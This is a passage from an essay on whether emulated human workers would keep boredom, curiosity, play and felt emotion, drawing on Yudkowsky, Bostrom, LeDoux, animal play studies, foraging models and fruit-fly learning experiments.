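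Boredom may have evolved because it made people's ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky therefore denies that any rational agent must sometimes get bored just because it has to balance exploration against exploitation. He writes that boredom is "a way of exploring, but not the only way for an ideal optimizing ...".

He contrasts this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would divide its resources between looking for better methods and gathering materials and making paperclips. It would always use the best method known so far, however often it had used it before. It would search a great deal at first, then search less and produce more as improvements became smaller and harder to find. It might hardly need trial and error, since comparing methods by abstract reasoning can take fewer resources. An emulated accountant who worked like this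 would try many ways of reconciling accounts during training, and her copies would then use the best one indefinitely.

The first commenter under the post (presumably Hanson, since others address him as Robin) doubts Yudkowsky's account of the human taste for novelty. He says many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car or a promotion for status. Others reply that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that hardly anyone could bear the sameness of a single video game level. If the first commenter is right, employers could find people who tolerate repetition without redesigning anybody, much as Caplan expects.

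Another commenter argues that boredom is useful to any efficient searcher, because a searcher that keeps sampling the same region will miss what lies elsewhere. On this account, the paperclip machine avoids boredom only because it has nowhere left to search. The disagreement is partly about what "boredom" means. Both sides accept that a good searcher moves on when there is nothing more to find in a region. But a human may also abandon the best available method just because she is sick of it, which an efficient searcher wouldn't do.

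The commenter does expose a limit in the paperclip example. Making paperclips is a fixed goal, and a good method stays good. A lawyer's clients, rivals and statutes keep changing, so she would have to keep searching for new answers, and how much searching was worthwhile would depend on how quickly her old ones went out of date. But needing to search doesn't show that she would need to dislike repetition.

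A third comment gives boredom a different function, which is to stop a person from spending the whole day on one of her many goals. She gets bored when her current activity isn't serving the others. A short-lived copy made for a single task would have little use for boredom. A template that trained staff and looked after clients would need some way to divide its time, though a scheduling program might be enough.

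An emulation would start with human boredom, which the paperclip machine never had. The third view therefore also needs an explanation of how something else would replace human boredom.

### Hiring other minds' abilities

Bostrom describes one way this could happen in a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers". Neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that perform particular jobs and to connect them to other uploads. These modules may need training before they can communicate. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Some modules specialise in translating between standards.

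Uploads then begin to pay for work they used to do themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent time on an arithmetic module. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and manage its property. Some uploads prefer to keep doing these tasks themselves. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them.

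In this scenario, human minds could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them. Each purchase makes sense by itself, but after enough of them it is unclear whether anyone remains to benefit. Most people think that in a corporation, however complex, only the members feel anything. Bostrom fears a rich society of similarly complex structures with no conscious members, which would be in a sense "uninhabited".

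He doesn't include curiosity or play among the things an upload might outsource, but his list is easy to extend to them. The emulated lawyer could subscribe to a service that read every new judgment and flagged the few that mattered to her clients. She would then gain less from reading judgments out of curiosity. If play is a form of practice, she could rent a trained skill instead of playing.

An emulation runs a whole brain, so if an emulated lawyer rents an arithmetic module, her computer still simulates the neurons she used for sums. Renting saves her time, but it reduces her hardware bill only if engineers can also remove those neurons. Similarly, a search service would make her curiosity less useful without removing it. Selection would then act against curiosity only if it used up working time.

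Bostrom concedes that human-sized bundles of abilities might be the most efficient. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, in which case common standards would be almost unworkable. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which can't copy their modules at will or send dense signals to one another.

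He refers readers to the economics of the firm, especially the work of Ronald Coase. Coase argued that companies do some jobs themselves because finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier also costs money. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the lawyer's habit of reading around her subject uses working time worth 50 cents a day, and that a search module would find the same cases for 20 cents. She gains by using the module only if explaining what she needs and checking the results cost less than 30 cents.

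The hardest part of outsourcing a search to a module may be explaining what to look for. A curious lawyer sometimes notices that an obscure court judgment matters to a client although nobody told her to look for it. To get that judgment from a module, she would have to know what she was missing, or the module would need about as much information about her clients as she has. Routine searches should therefore be easier to outsource than open-ended ones, so a lawyer might buy routine searches and still rely on her own curiosity for the rest.

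### Fear without the feeling

For emotion, the main support comes from neuroscience. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) distinguishes the brain's detection of threats from the conscious feeling of fear. In the standard experiment, a rat hears a tone and receives a mild electric shock. Later it freezes at the tone alone, and its heart rate and hormone levels change. Researchers have traced this learning to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, where pairing the tone with the shock strengthens certain connections until the tone can trigger the response by itself.

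LeDoux says that nothing in this sequence requires the rat to feel afraid, and he regrets having called the circuit a "fear system". He prefers "survival circuit", a term he introduced in *Rethinking the emotional brain* (2012). Other survival circuits deal with food, fluids, body temperature and reproduction.

The evidence from humans is more persuasive, since they can report what they feel. People's bodies respond to threats presented below the level of awareness, yet they report no particular feeling, even when told to look for one. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex also respond physically to threats they aren't aware of seeing. People with damage to the hippocampus, which supports conscious memory, can learn to respond to a warning signal without remembering that they learned it. People with damage to the amygdala remember the training but don't acquire the response.

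LeDoux uses "fear" only for the feeling. His evidence suggests that a coordinated emotional state can serve some of the same functions without being felt, but not that a worker could do without the coordinated state. His most useful observation for that further claim is that even single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, perform similar survival functions. Avoiding damage evidently doesn't require a human kind of brain, although an amoeba's behavior is far simpler than a lawyer's.

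Most of this evidence concerns fast reactions to simple signals. LeDoux accepts that conscious fear can cause some actions, and he thinks some fears, such as being late for an appointment or failing at a task, don't depend on survival circuits at all. He thinks these fears arise when a person becomes aware that their well-being is at stake. The fears that would matter most in an emulated lawyer's job, such as missing a filing deadline, are of this kind, so the case that she could do without feeling is weakest for them.

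The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave emotional states a larger role. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, he held that all mammals share certain affective states, which arise below the cortex and drive behaviour without depending on thought. One of them, which he called SEEKING, produces the urge to explore, and without it no mammal would leave the nest. Another, PLAY, drives the rough-and-tumble of the young. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* adds that he spent his career gathering evidence that animals experience these states. If they do, the feeling may be part of what makes a mammal explore, and an engineer who removed it might be left with an emulation that never explored.

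The same article cites experiments in which crayfish came to prefer places where they had received amphetamine. This shows that the drug rewards crayfish, but LeDoux can reply that the circuits behind reward are separate from those behind conscious pleasure. The dispute is far from settled, and Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, found no consensus even on whether the word "fear" properly applies to animals.

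More recent replies give consciousness a narrower role. Lundh (2026) reviews LeDoux's 2023 book, *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human*, and compares it with two rival accounts. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks animals regulate their bodies more efficiently because they feel hunger, pain and tiredness. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think an animal needs consciousness to learn about new combinations of stimuli, but often doesn't need it to use what it has learned. Lundh points out that if they are right, consciousness must come before the mental models that LeDoux believes can run without it.

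If Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal applied to emulations, a template would need to be conscious while it learned a job, but copies that only repeated the job might not. Employers would then have a reason to suppress consciousness in the copies if doing so saved money, and most workers at any moment might feel nothing. The proposal is about animals, though, and a redesigned mind might learn in some other way. Copies might also need to stay conscious, because even a routine job brings occasional surprises that they would have to learn from.

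### What a substitute would have to beat

If employers could get a trait's benefit in some other way, it would no longer be enough for the benefit *b* to exceed the cost *c*. Let *b*ₛ and *c*ₛ be the benefit and cost of the best substitute for each copy, and let *k* be the one-off cost of developing it, which *N* copies share. An employer who cares only about profit keeps the original trait as long as

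*b* − *c* > *b*ₛ − *c*ₛ − *k*/*N*.

The animal record provides almost no evidence about this inequality, because animals never had the option of renting a search module. If a study proved that play makes young rats better at dealing with unfamiliar dangers, it would support the claim that emulations in a similar position needed that kind of preparation, but it would not show that they would get it by playing or that they would enjoy it.

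Cheap copying also helps the substitute, because the copies share its development cost. If developing it cost a million dollars and a million copies used it, each copy's share would be one dollar. A substitute that did the same work and saved 10 cents a day per copy would repay that dollar in ten days. In nature a new design has to spread over many generations, whereas a firm could make the change once in a template and copy the result.

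The arguments above depend on a workable substitute existing and being cheaper than the original, and they establish neither. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine is imaginary, Bostrom offers his modules only as a possibility, and LeDoux's survival circuits are already part of the human brain. Hanson's doubts about redesigning brains also apply, since neural code may be too opaque for engineers to replace a brain's curiosity with anything cheaper.

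Even if engineers could make such changes, they might not foresee the results. Bostrom warns that recombining modules or enhancing emotional capacities could have effects nobody can fully predict. He suggests that an upload might first copy itself and give the copy authority to reverse the change if it went badly. Employers could do something similar by running altered and unaltered workers side by side. This comparison would catch a lawyer who wrote worse contracts, but it might miss one who had lost the habit of worrying, because she could do routine work perfectly for months before a case came along that ought to have worried her.

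Firms could also write worker software from scratch, without having to understand how the brain works. Software that did the emulations' jobs more cheaply could replace them without matching a human mind in general, and human curiosity would then disappear along with the emulations.

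## Whether play repays its costs, and how

Hanson expects emulations to keep playing because he thinks the benefits of play make up for its costs. Field biologists have tried to measure both in wild animals, and have had more success measuring the costs.

### What play costs

Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, summarise a 1991 study in which Harcourt counted 102 sea lion attacks on young South American fur seals. The sea lions killed 26 of the seals, 85% of them (about 22) while they were playing in tidal pools.

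How much riskier play was than other activities depends on how the pups divided their time. If they played for half the time they were within the sea lions' reach, an hour of play was about five and a half times as deadly as an hour of anything else there. If they played for 85% of that time, play added no risk. The pools may also have been dangerous whatever the pups did in them. Jones, Wood and colleagues (2020) describe a similar problem for Antarctic fur seal pups, which learn by playing and swimming in places where other seals and predators may injure or kill them.

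Play can also slow growth. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, studied wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. They estimated the young monkeys' growth from photographs and kept track of how much food the forest offered. Monkeys that spent more time in energetic play grew more slowly, and differences in play accounted for up to 50% of the variance in growth. (This means that play went with up to half of the variation between individuals. It doesn't mean that a playful monkey lost half its growth.)

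Earlier studies found that playful young animals grow faster, but they didn't take food into account, and a well-fed infant can both play and grow quickly. Slower growth probably delays maturity. Innovations Report's *A childhood dilemma* adds that the more playful monkeys risk having fewer offspring, although the study measured growth and skills, not offspring.

The main drawback of play for an emulation would be lost working time, which is hardly a concern for an infant monkey while its mother feeds it. An emulation would have no body to grow and no predators, such as sea lions, to watch for.

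### What playful animals gain

The macaques also provide some of the best evidence that play is useful. In *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, Berghänel (2016) followed 17 of them from birth and recorded when each first showed each of 38 movement skills. Agile infants might play more simply because they can, so he looked at how much each infant had played before it acquired a skill. Those that had played more acquired the skill at a younger age. Males played more than females, learned faster and stayed smaller. When food was more plentiful, males put the extra energy mainly into play and females into growth, which may reflect what each sex has to do as an adult.

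Learning to leap a few weeks early is useful only if it leads to something else, such as better survival. In *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, Fagen and Fagen (2009) studied survival directly, using records of young bears at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994. The couple spent their summers there watching bears from a platform in a tree for 12 to 15 hours a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown Bears Eternally Playful, Say Researchers*. Young bears that played more were more likely to survive to independence. Fagen and Fagen used regression to check whether the bears' physical condition, litter size, the salmon supply or the mother could explain this, and concluded that these factors did not fully explain it.

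Even if that conclusion is right, these factors could explain part of the association. A regression also can't adjust for factors that nobody recorded. For example, an observer on a platform might miss a cub's mild infection, which could make the cub play a little less than its sister and die the following winter.

Mallpress and Špinka (2023), in *The practicality of practice*, mention Belding's ground squirrels as another species in which play seems to have long-term benefits. Nunes studied how females' play as juveniles related to their behaviour and reproductive success as yearlings. But Mallpress and Špinka say it is still unclear how play leads to survival in such cases.

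The evidence is weaker for the common idea that play-fighting makes animals better fighters. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of yellow-bellied marmots in which animals that dominated others in play tended to dominate them later outside play. This doesn't show that play helped, because a strong marmot would probably win both kinds of encounter even if play taught it nothing. In wild meerkats, Sharpe found that play-fighting had no effect on later success in fights.

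The meerkat result is stronger evidence than it might seem. If healthy young play more and healthy adults win more fights, play and later success in fights should be correlated even when play is useless. Sharpe found no effect despite this bias towards finding one.

Pigs ought to be a good species for finding a benefit of play, because their play-fights closely resemble real ones. Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, filmed 263 piglets for an hour and a half a day on six days before weaning. Weeks later they put pairs of strangers together, then mixed whole groups, and counted the scratches. Piglets that had received play invitations from many partners had fewer scratches after the paired contest (p = 0.01), but almost nothing else about their play predicted injuries at any stage. If play had no effect, a dozen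 independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. An earlier study, which Weller and colleagues cite, found that play-fighting made female pigs more likely to win contests and males less likely, a difference that simple practice wouldn't explain.

The evidence that play improves movement skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves fighting. Neither is much use to an emulated lawyer, so play would need some more general benefit to be worthwhile for her.

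### Separating the effect of play from good health

The most convincing test would assign young animals at random to play more or less while their food, company and exercise stayed the same. This is hard to arrange because keeping an animal alone to stop it playing also deprives it of everything else that company provides. Mallpress and Špinka cite work that avoided isolation by raising young rats with a partner from another strain, so that they missed some of the experience that play normally provides. However, the partner may have differed in other ways too.

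In the pig studies, the researchers opened a gap between some neighbouring pens so that litters could mix. This gave piglets new playmates, but earlier work had found no sign that it changed how often they play-fought, so it was poorly suited to testing the effects of more play. Weller and colleagues also compared playful pigs with less playful ones (averaging about 41 and 13 recorded play-fights), but these pigs played more or less of their own accord and might have differed in vigour from birth.

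Without an experiment, the order of events can help show what caused what. In the macaques, play came before the skill, so the skill can't have caused that play. An infant that develops quickly in every way might still play early and climb early without one causing the other. But if good health explained both, the playful macaques should have grown faster than others with the same food supply. They grew more slowly, which makes that explanation unlikely, though there were only 17 animals.

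### What play might be for

Webber and Lee call the search for a single function of play fruitless. Several accounts could be true at once, and they make different predictions about when an animal should play, and so about whether an emulation would benefit from playing.

Practice is perhaps the most common explanation for play. Karl Groos, who proposed it formally in the 1890s, thought that young animals play to rehearse what they will need as adults. If so, play should resemble the serious activity, come before it and fade once the animal is competent. Wild orangutans fit this fairly well. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* reports that their solitary play is most frequent in the first four years and almost stops around weaning, at six or seven. Solitary play with objects lasts longer at Suaq, where orangutans feed in complicated ways and regularly use sticks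 as tools. The practice explanation predicts this difference, although the sites also differ in other ways, including the shape of the forest.

According to a narrower version of the practice account, play during a sensitive period early in life helps develop muscles and the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. An emulation copied from an adult would not gain this benefit, because the original's brain had already developed.

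Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play trains animals for the unexpected. They suggested that animals deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage, for instance by spinning or falling over, and so learn to recover their balance and composure when mistakes do little harm. If so, play should be varied and awkward rather than efficient, and it should make animals better at coping with surprises in general. The somersaults and pirouettes of sea lions look more like this self-handicapping than like rehearsal. Pigs handicap themselves little, if at all, when they play-fight, so the weak results in pigs are little evidence for or against this account.

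The idea that play prepares animals for the unexpected is the account most favourable to play among emulations, because a worker who already knows her job may still meet situations that nobody trained her for. But it is hard to test. Researchers have to choose a surprise that is new to the animals and matters to them, and if they find no benefit, they may just have chosen the wrong surprise.

Social bonding is a different kind of benefit because it can be immediate. Play may build trust between animals that will later cooperate, or reduce tension between rivals. If so, animals should play more where relations are tolerant. Young Tonkean macaques, which live in tolerant groups, do play together more than young Japanese macaques, whose hierarchy is stricter. But Llamazares-Martín and Palagi attribute the difference partly to Japanese macaque mothers, who are more protective and limit whom their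 infants meet. Bonding also can't explain why animals play alone.

Weller and colleagues tested a related idea, that play-fighting teaches animals to size up opponents. They expected playful pigs to compare an opponent's strength with their own before deciding how long to fight. But in 19 contests between playful pigs, each pig seemed to fight until it reached a limit set by its own strength. The 19 contests between less playful pigs fitted neither pattern. Weller and colleagues suggest that play may at least teach a pig how strong it is, which they had also predicted. An emulated worker might learn her own limits in the same way, though her employer could simply show her records of her past performance.

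Under Burghardt's surplus resource theory, play need not have had any benefit, at least at first. In this account, young mammals get reliable food from their mothers and play because they have time and energy they can't use for anything else. The macaque evidence contradicts the strict form of the theory, in which play never takes energy away from growth. But the macaques did play less when food was short, so a surplus may help explain when animals play, even if it doesn't explain why play lasted. An emulation at subsistence would by definition have little surplus.

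One computer model suggests that useless play could spread. Auerbach and colleagues simulated animals that could forage or rest, then added a few mutants that sometimes played instead of resting. The mutants became established in small numbers, apparently because they used up limited food faster, which hurt their competitors. The persistence of play is therefore weaker evidence that it is beneficial, at least for rare kinds of play. The same effect probably wouldn't protect a playful emulation, which would have to buy the computing time it wasted.

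### Foraging, playing or resting

Mallpress and Špinka built a model to find out when practice alone would justify play. They deliberately made play look like a bad deal. A young mammal has some free time in each of 200 steps between leaving its nest and reaching sexual maturity, and it can forage, play or rest. In the basic set-up:

- Foraging costs 2 units of energy and brings in 5 with probability 0.7. It improves an ability by one point with probability 0.8.
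- Play costs 3 units and brings in nothing. It improves the same ability with probability 0.5.
- Resting costs 1 unit and teaches nothing.

Foraging therefore uses less energy than play, gives better practice, and brings in food. Play's only advantage is that it is safer. The chance of being killed is 0.0002 per step of play, compared with 0.002 per step of foraging. A parent provides some food for the first 50 steps. To succeed, the animal must reach maturity with at least 150 units of energy.

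The best choice depends on the animal's energy *x*, its ability *a* and the time *t*. The model finds it by starting at the end, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, and working backwards. In outline, the value of choosing activity *i* is

*U*ᵢ(*x*, *a*, *t*) = (1 − *m*ᵢ) × E[*U*\*(*x*′, *a*′, *t* + 1)],

where *m*ᵢ is the risk of being killed, *x*′ and *a*′ are the energy and ability that result, E is the average over chance outcomes, and *U*\* is the value of making the best choice from then on. At each step the animal picks the activity with the highest *U*ᵢ.

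The version with predators shows why play can be the better choice. A complete beginner faces a risk of 0.005 each time it forages, and this risk falls steadily to 0.0002 as its ability rises from 0 to 100. The risk per point of ability gained is 0.005 / 0.8 = 0.00625 for a beginner that learns by foraging and 0.0002 / 0.5 = 0.0004 for one that plays, so play is nearly 16 times safer as a way of learning. A step of play leaves the animal 4.5 energy units worse off on average than a step of foraging, but the animal can make up the difference later, when foraging is less dangerous.

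Mallpress and Špinka ran four versions, which differ in what the ability is good for and whether the animal can learn it by foraging. They also varied the starting ability to see when play would take up less than 5% of the animal's free time before maturity.

| What ability improves | Does foraging teach it? | When animals play | Highest starting ability with at least 5% play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety while foraging | Yes | All free time until weaning, less afterwards | 85 |
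| Success in foraging | Yes | About 40% of animals at any time early on, none soon after weaning | 0 |
| Chance of reproducing | No | At least 20% of animals throughout, about 60% near maturity | 90 |
| Chance of reproducing | Yes | From about step 25, giving way to rest by about step 150 | 40 |

Play is most robust in the third version, where it is the only way to learn. It persists even if it uses 14 units of energy a step or improves ability only once in a hundred steps. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that this is unsurprising. Animals still play in the fourth version, where foraging is better practice, but they start only after they have secured enough food.

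The result depends on play being safer than serious work. In the predator version, foraging has to be about six times as dangerous for a beginner as play before play reaches 5%. Harcourt's fur seals show that play isn't always safer. Mallpress and Špinka say that the model may not apply to every species, so the seals don't refute it, but the assumption needs checking case by case.

The model also doesn't explain why the safe activity should be play. It would work the same if the animal spent those steps on repetitive drills. Mallpress and Špinka only speculate about why play might be better. Real prey struggles and real ground is uneven, so varied practice may prepare an animal better than perfect repetition. Play may also train several abilities at once, or help the animal discover actions it would never have drilled. For highly repetitive tasks, they think deliberate practice may be better.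 An employer who needed a million copies of an emulation to fill in the same form would have little reason to prefer play.

### Copies that start with the skill

Mallpress and Špinka don't discuss emulations, so applying their model to them is an inference. A copy of a trained lawyer would start at a high level of ability, which a young animal has yet to reach. An animal that starts at an ability of 100 in the model has nothing left to learn, so any energy it spends on play is wasted. One that starts a little below 100 has few points to gain, and in the version with predators it can already forage fairly safely. At an ability of 85, learning by foraging is only about three times as dangerous per point as learning by play.

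Legal skill mainly helps a lawyer to earn her living, so the closest comparison is probably the version in which ability improves foraging success. That version is the least favourable to play. In it, animals play for 5% of their free time only if they start with no ability and get enough food from a parent. The exact threshold doesn't mean much, because play in this version is sensitive to small changes in the settings. The ability scale was also designed for wildcats, and nobody knows where a lawyer would fall on it. Mallpress and Špinka claim only qualitative predictions. But in all four versions, practice is worth less to an animal that is already competent.

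Restoring workers from saved copies would further reduce the value of safe practice. A kitten killed by a mistake on its first hunt can't learn from it, but an emulation that failed could start again from a copy saved the previous evening. Restoring a lawyer wouldn't undo her client's loss in court, so employers would still want trainees to make their mistakes on invented clients first. They could use mock trials, which needn't be playful.

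Short-lived copies would also have less time to benefit from what they learned. In the predator version, play falls below 5% if the animal has fewer than about 175 steps to reach maturity. This may be partly because it has to collect the same amount of energy in less time, a constraint with no exact equivalent for an emulation that lives for an afternoon. But the basic problem is similar, because practice has to come before the work it is meant to improve.

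The inference is weakest where jobs change. In the model, ability never fades and what counts as ability never changes. Suppose a new statute makes so much of a lawyer's knowledge useless that her score on such a scale falls from 95 to 60. Some practice might then be worthwhile again, at least if the predator version is a fair guide. Grunloh and Mangel have published a model of play in which skill declines over time, and Mallpress and Špinka suggest adding such a decline to their own model. The extended model might justify occasional play by experienced workers, but only if an hour of play turned out to be better than an hour spent reading the statute.

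### Adults that still play

Adults play in enough mammal species to suggest that practice is not the only benefit of play. If play only built competence, adults would have little reason to do it, and in most mammals they do play little. In sea lions and fur seals, play begins in infancy, peaks in the juvenile years and disappears in adulthood. But Renouf and Lawson (1987), in *Quantitative aspects of harbour seal (Phoca vitulina) play*, found that juvenile harbour seals played only slightly more often than adults. As the weaning and mating season arrived, the adults played more and the juveniles played less.

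Adult play is also common in bonobos and ring-tailed lemurs. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi associate it with species in which relationships don't depend on aggression and male and female roles are well balanced. Adult lowland gorillas, whose males compete strongly for mates, usually don't play. This pattern fits the idea that adult play maintains relationships, which need upkeep, whereas the ability to climb a tree may not.

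Alternatively, bonobos may play more than gorillas because play is less dangerous in tolerant species, even if they gain no more from each bout. A play-fight between two adult gorillas could turn into a real one, and either might be badly hurt. Comparing species can't separate these explanations. The social account also doesn't fit every case neatly. Brown bears live mostly alone, yet *Social play in wild brown bears of varying age-sex class* (Clapham and Kitchin, 2016) describes wild bears of different ages playing with partners from outside their own litters, and says that the function of such play in solitary species is unclear.

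This evidence is more relevant to emulations copied from adults than the studies of infants are, but there is much less of it. It suggests that play would be most likely to survive among colleagues who worked together for a long time and had little to fear from one another. A copy that worked alone for an hour would have no relationships to maintain. A team might have some, but if its members competed for the right to be copied again, a friendly contest could become as risky for them as it is for gorillas.

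## When curiosity pays and when it stops paying

Biologists struggle to measure the value of play, partly because it may do several things at once. The value of curiosity is easier to measure. Curiosity brings in information, which is useful only if it changes what an animal or a worker does later. So in a simple hypothetical case, we can calculate how long a discovery has to stay useful to make up for the time spent on it.

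### The price of a trial

Suppose the emulated lawyer drafts contracts by a method that earns 0.6 units per period. She hears of another method. With probability 0.3 it would earn 1 unit in every period, and otherwise it would never earn anything. She can find out which by using it for one period.

On average she earns 0.3 in the trial period instead of 0.6, so the trial costs her 0.3. If the new method works, she switches to it and earns 0.4 more in every later period. If it fails, she goes back to the old one and loses nothing further. Her expected gain is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 per later period, so she needs 0.3 / 0.12 = 2.5 later periods to break even, or three whole periods. A copy with only two periods left would do better to stick with the old method.

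In a constant world she tries the new method once and stops, because she would learn nothing new from a second trial. Copies made after the trial don't need to repeat it, since they remember how it went. If there were a hundred untried methods, she would experiment for longer, but only until she found one that worked. After that, a lasting taste for novelty would gain her nothing, and she would lose at least 0.4 each time she acted on it.

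### Findings that go out of date

Now let the world change. In each period there is a probability *c* that her finding expires. A court reinterprets a standard clause, say, and the new method again has a 0.3 chance of working, whatever she learned about it before. Assume that she notices the change at once and at no cost. A finding then holds for (1 − *c*)/*c* later periods on average, so a trial pays when

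0.12 × (1 − *c*)/*c* > 0.3,

which is true only if *c* is below about 0.29. If she makes one new trial after each change, her average gain over a lawyer who never tries anything is 0.12 − 0.42*c* per period.

| Chance per period that a finding expires | Later periods it holds, on average | Share of periods worth spending on trials | Average gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1% | 0.116 |
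| 0.1 | 9 | 10% | 0.078 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 25% | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | None | 0 |

As the pace of change increases, the time worth spending on trials rises and then falls to zero. Exploring is pointless when nothing changes, and also when change is very fast, because each answer is then out of date before the explorer can make much use of it.

This result depends on workers still having a safe option after a change. Here that option is the old method, which earns 0.6 whatever the courts do. If a change also cut its earnings to 0.2, the untried method would be the better bet even for a single period, and she would have to explore no matter how soon the answer went out of date.

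The assumption that she notices changes without effort is also optimistic. A lawyer who has switched to the new method will notice when it stops working, because her earnings fall. One who tried it, found it useless and went back gets no such signal if it later becomes good. To find out, she would have to try it again now and then, without any particular reason to think it had improved. Curiosity, or the human boredom that Yudkowsky discusses, might prompt her to do this, though a calendar reminder might work as well.

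Change also differs from noise, and an evolutionary model in *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, a study of birds called grackles, treats the two separately. Its 300 simulated birds each make 1,000 choices between two behaviours. One setting controls how often the rewarded behaviour changes, and another controls how often the right behaviour goes unrewarded by chance. The lawyer's example includes only change. If a good method sometimes earned nothing because a client fell ill, one bad result would no longer prove that the method was useless. The lawyer would need more trials to find out, and more time to recoup their cost.

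### One explorer and many workers

If the lawyer can tell other copies what she finds, they can use it too. Three later periods of work are still enough to make up for the trial, but it no longer matters who does the work, so three copies could work one period each.

If *N* copies use the result, a trial is worthwhile as long as *c* is below *N*/(*N* + 2.5). This threshold is 0.29 for one lawyer, as found above, and about 0.998 for a thousand copies, so with a thousand copies a trial would be worthwhile even if nearly every finding expired after a single period.

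Yet hardly any of those thousand copies would have to explore. When *c* is 0.1, a lawyer on her own should spend 10% of her time on trials. A thousand copies who share results need only one trial every ten periods in total, which takes 0.01% of their combined time. A real firm would have many untried methods and could use more explorers, but its total gain from exploring could still be very large while a typical worker did none.

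A single owner could assign a copy to explore. But among emulations that worked for themselves, the explorer would pay for the trial and her rivals would use the result for free. In models of animals that learn from one another, copying works best when most others have found things out for themselves. As copiers spread, there is less new information to copy, until copying and exploring work equally well. By that reasoning, competition between independent emulations would make explorers scarce but not eliminate them. If explorers could sell their findings, more emulations would explore.

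### Change between lives and within them

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens applied similar reasoning to the evolution of learning, in a model that separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. Selection favours learning when conditions differ between generations but hold long enough within one life for an animal to use what it has learned. If conditions never change, a fixed behaviour can be right from birth, and the animal avoids the mistakes it would make while learning. Learning is no use when conditions change by the hour, because earlier lessons no longer apply.

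Suppose the best fixed behaviour is right in a fraction *f* of cases, and an animal's own experience points to the right behaviour in a fraction *r*. If learning has no other disadvantage, learners do better when *r* > *f* and worse when *r* < *f*. For example, they do better if experience is right 90% of the time and the fixed behaviour 60%.

In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) describe a consensus that the timescale and predictability of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They also warn that "change" can mean different things in different models. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) compared simulated foragers that learned how rich their habitat was with others that followed a fixed rule about when to leave a patch of food.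 The conditions they tested included habitats that varied over time and from place to place. They treat the value of information as depending on what it takes to collect and how useful it is.

Comparisons between living species are a weak test of such models because they depend on guesses about the conditions each species faced in the past. Some biologists have therefore set the conditions themselves and let insects evolve in them.

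### Flies that evolved to learn

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept fruit flies for 51 generations in conditions that should favour learning. They used eight experimental populations and eight controls, with 150 adults in each generation. The flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, which tastes bitter, and the flies avoided it almost completely. The researchers then replaced both with fresh jelly without quinine. Six hours after the start, they began collecting eggs for the next generation, taking them only from the fruit that had never contained quinine.

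The fruit with quinine alternated each generation. A fly born with a taste for orange would therefore be right only half the time (*f* = 0.5), whereas one that remembered where it had met quinine would always be right (*r* = 1).

At first the flies showed no sign of remembering. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Mery (2003) reports in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* that they learned faster and remembered for longer. They also did better with apple and tomato jelly, which their ancestors had never met in the experiment, so the improvement wasn't limited to orange and pineapple. Without quinine, their preferences were the same as the controls'.

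In *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) came closer to testing the comparison between *r* and *f* itself. Over 30 generations of fruit flies, she varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. As theory predicted, whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. She and her supervisor, Stephens, published the experiment in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009), where they write that biologists have "few hard facts about how learning evolves".

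Selection can also determine what animals learn about. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, let flies evolve for 40 generations in places where either smell or colour was the reliable guide. Each population came to learn better about the cue its ancestors could rely on than about the other. If employers' choices affected emulations similarly, they might narrow curiosity instead of weakening it. Emulated lawyers chosen in an office where new judgments were the only useful news might stay keen on judgments and lose interest in nearly everything else.

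The hardest case for Stephens's account is an experiment in which the best choice never changed. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) bred some flies only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple, in every generation. Half of the populations first tasted quinine in the wrong fruit, so they could learn to avoid that fruit. By generation 46 these populations had become better at learning, while those that never tasted quinine had not. This is a problem for the account because one might expect flies in such a constant environment simply to evolve a fixed taste for the right fruit.

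Mery and Kawecki attribute this to the flies' imperfect inborn preferences. As long as a fly's instincts fall short of the best choice, learning can make up the difference. After 46 generations, the populations bred from pineapple with the chance to learn still laid only 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple when the researchers tested them without quinine. Learning would stop being useful if that figure reached 100%, but the flies' response to selection had slowed, so it may never get there. In that case, the advantage of learning could be permanent even though the best choice never changed.

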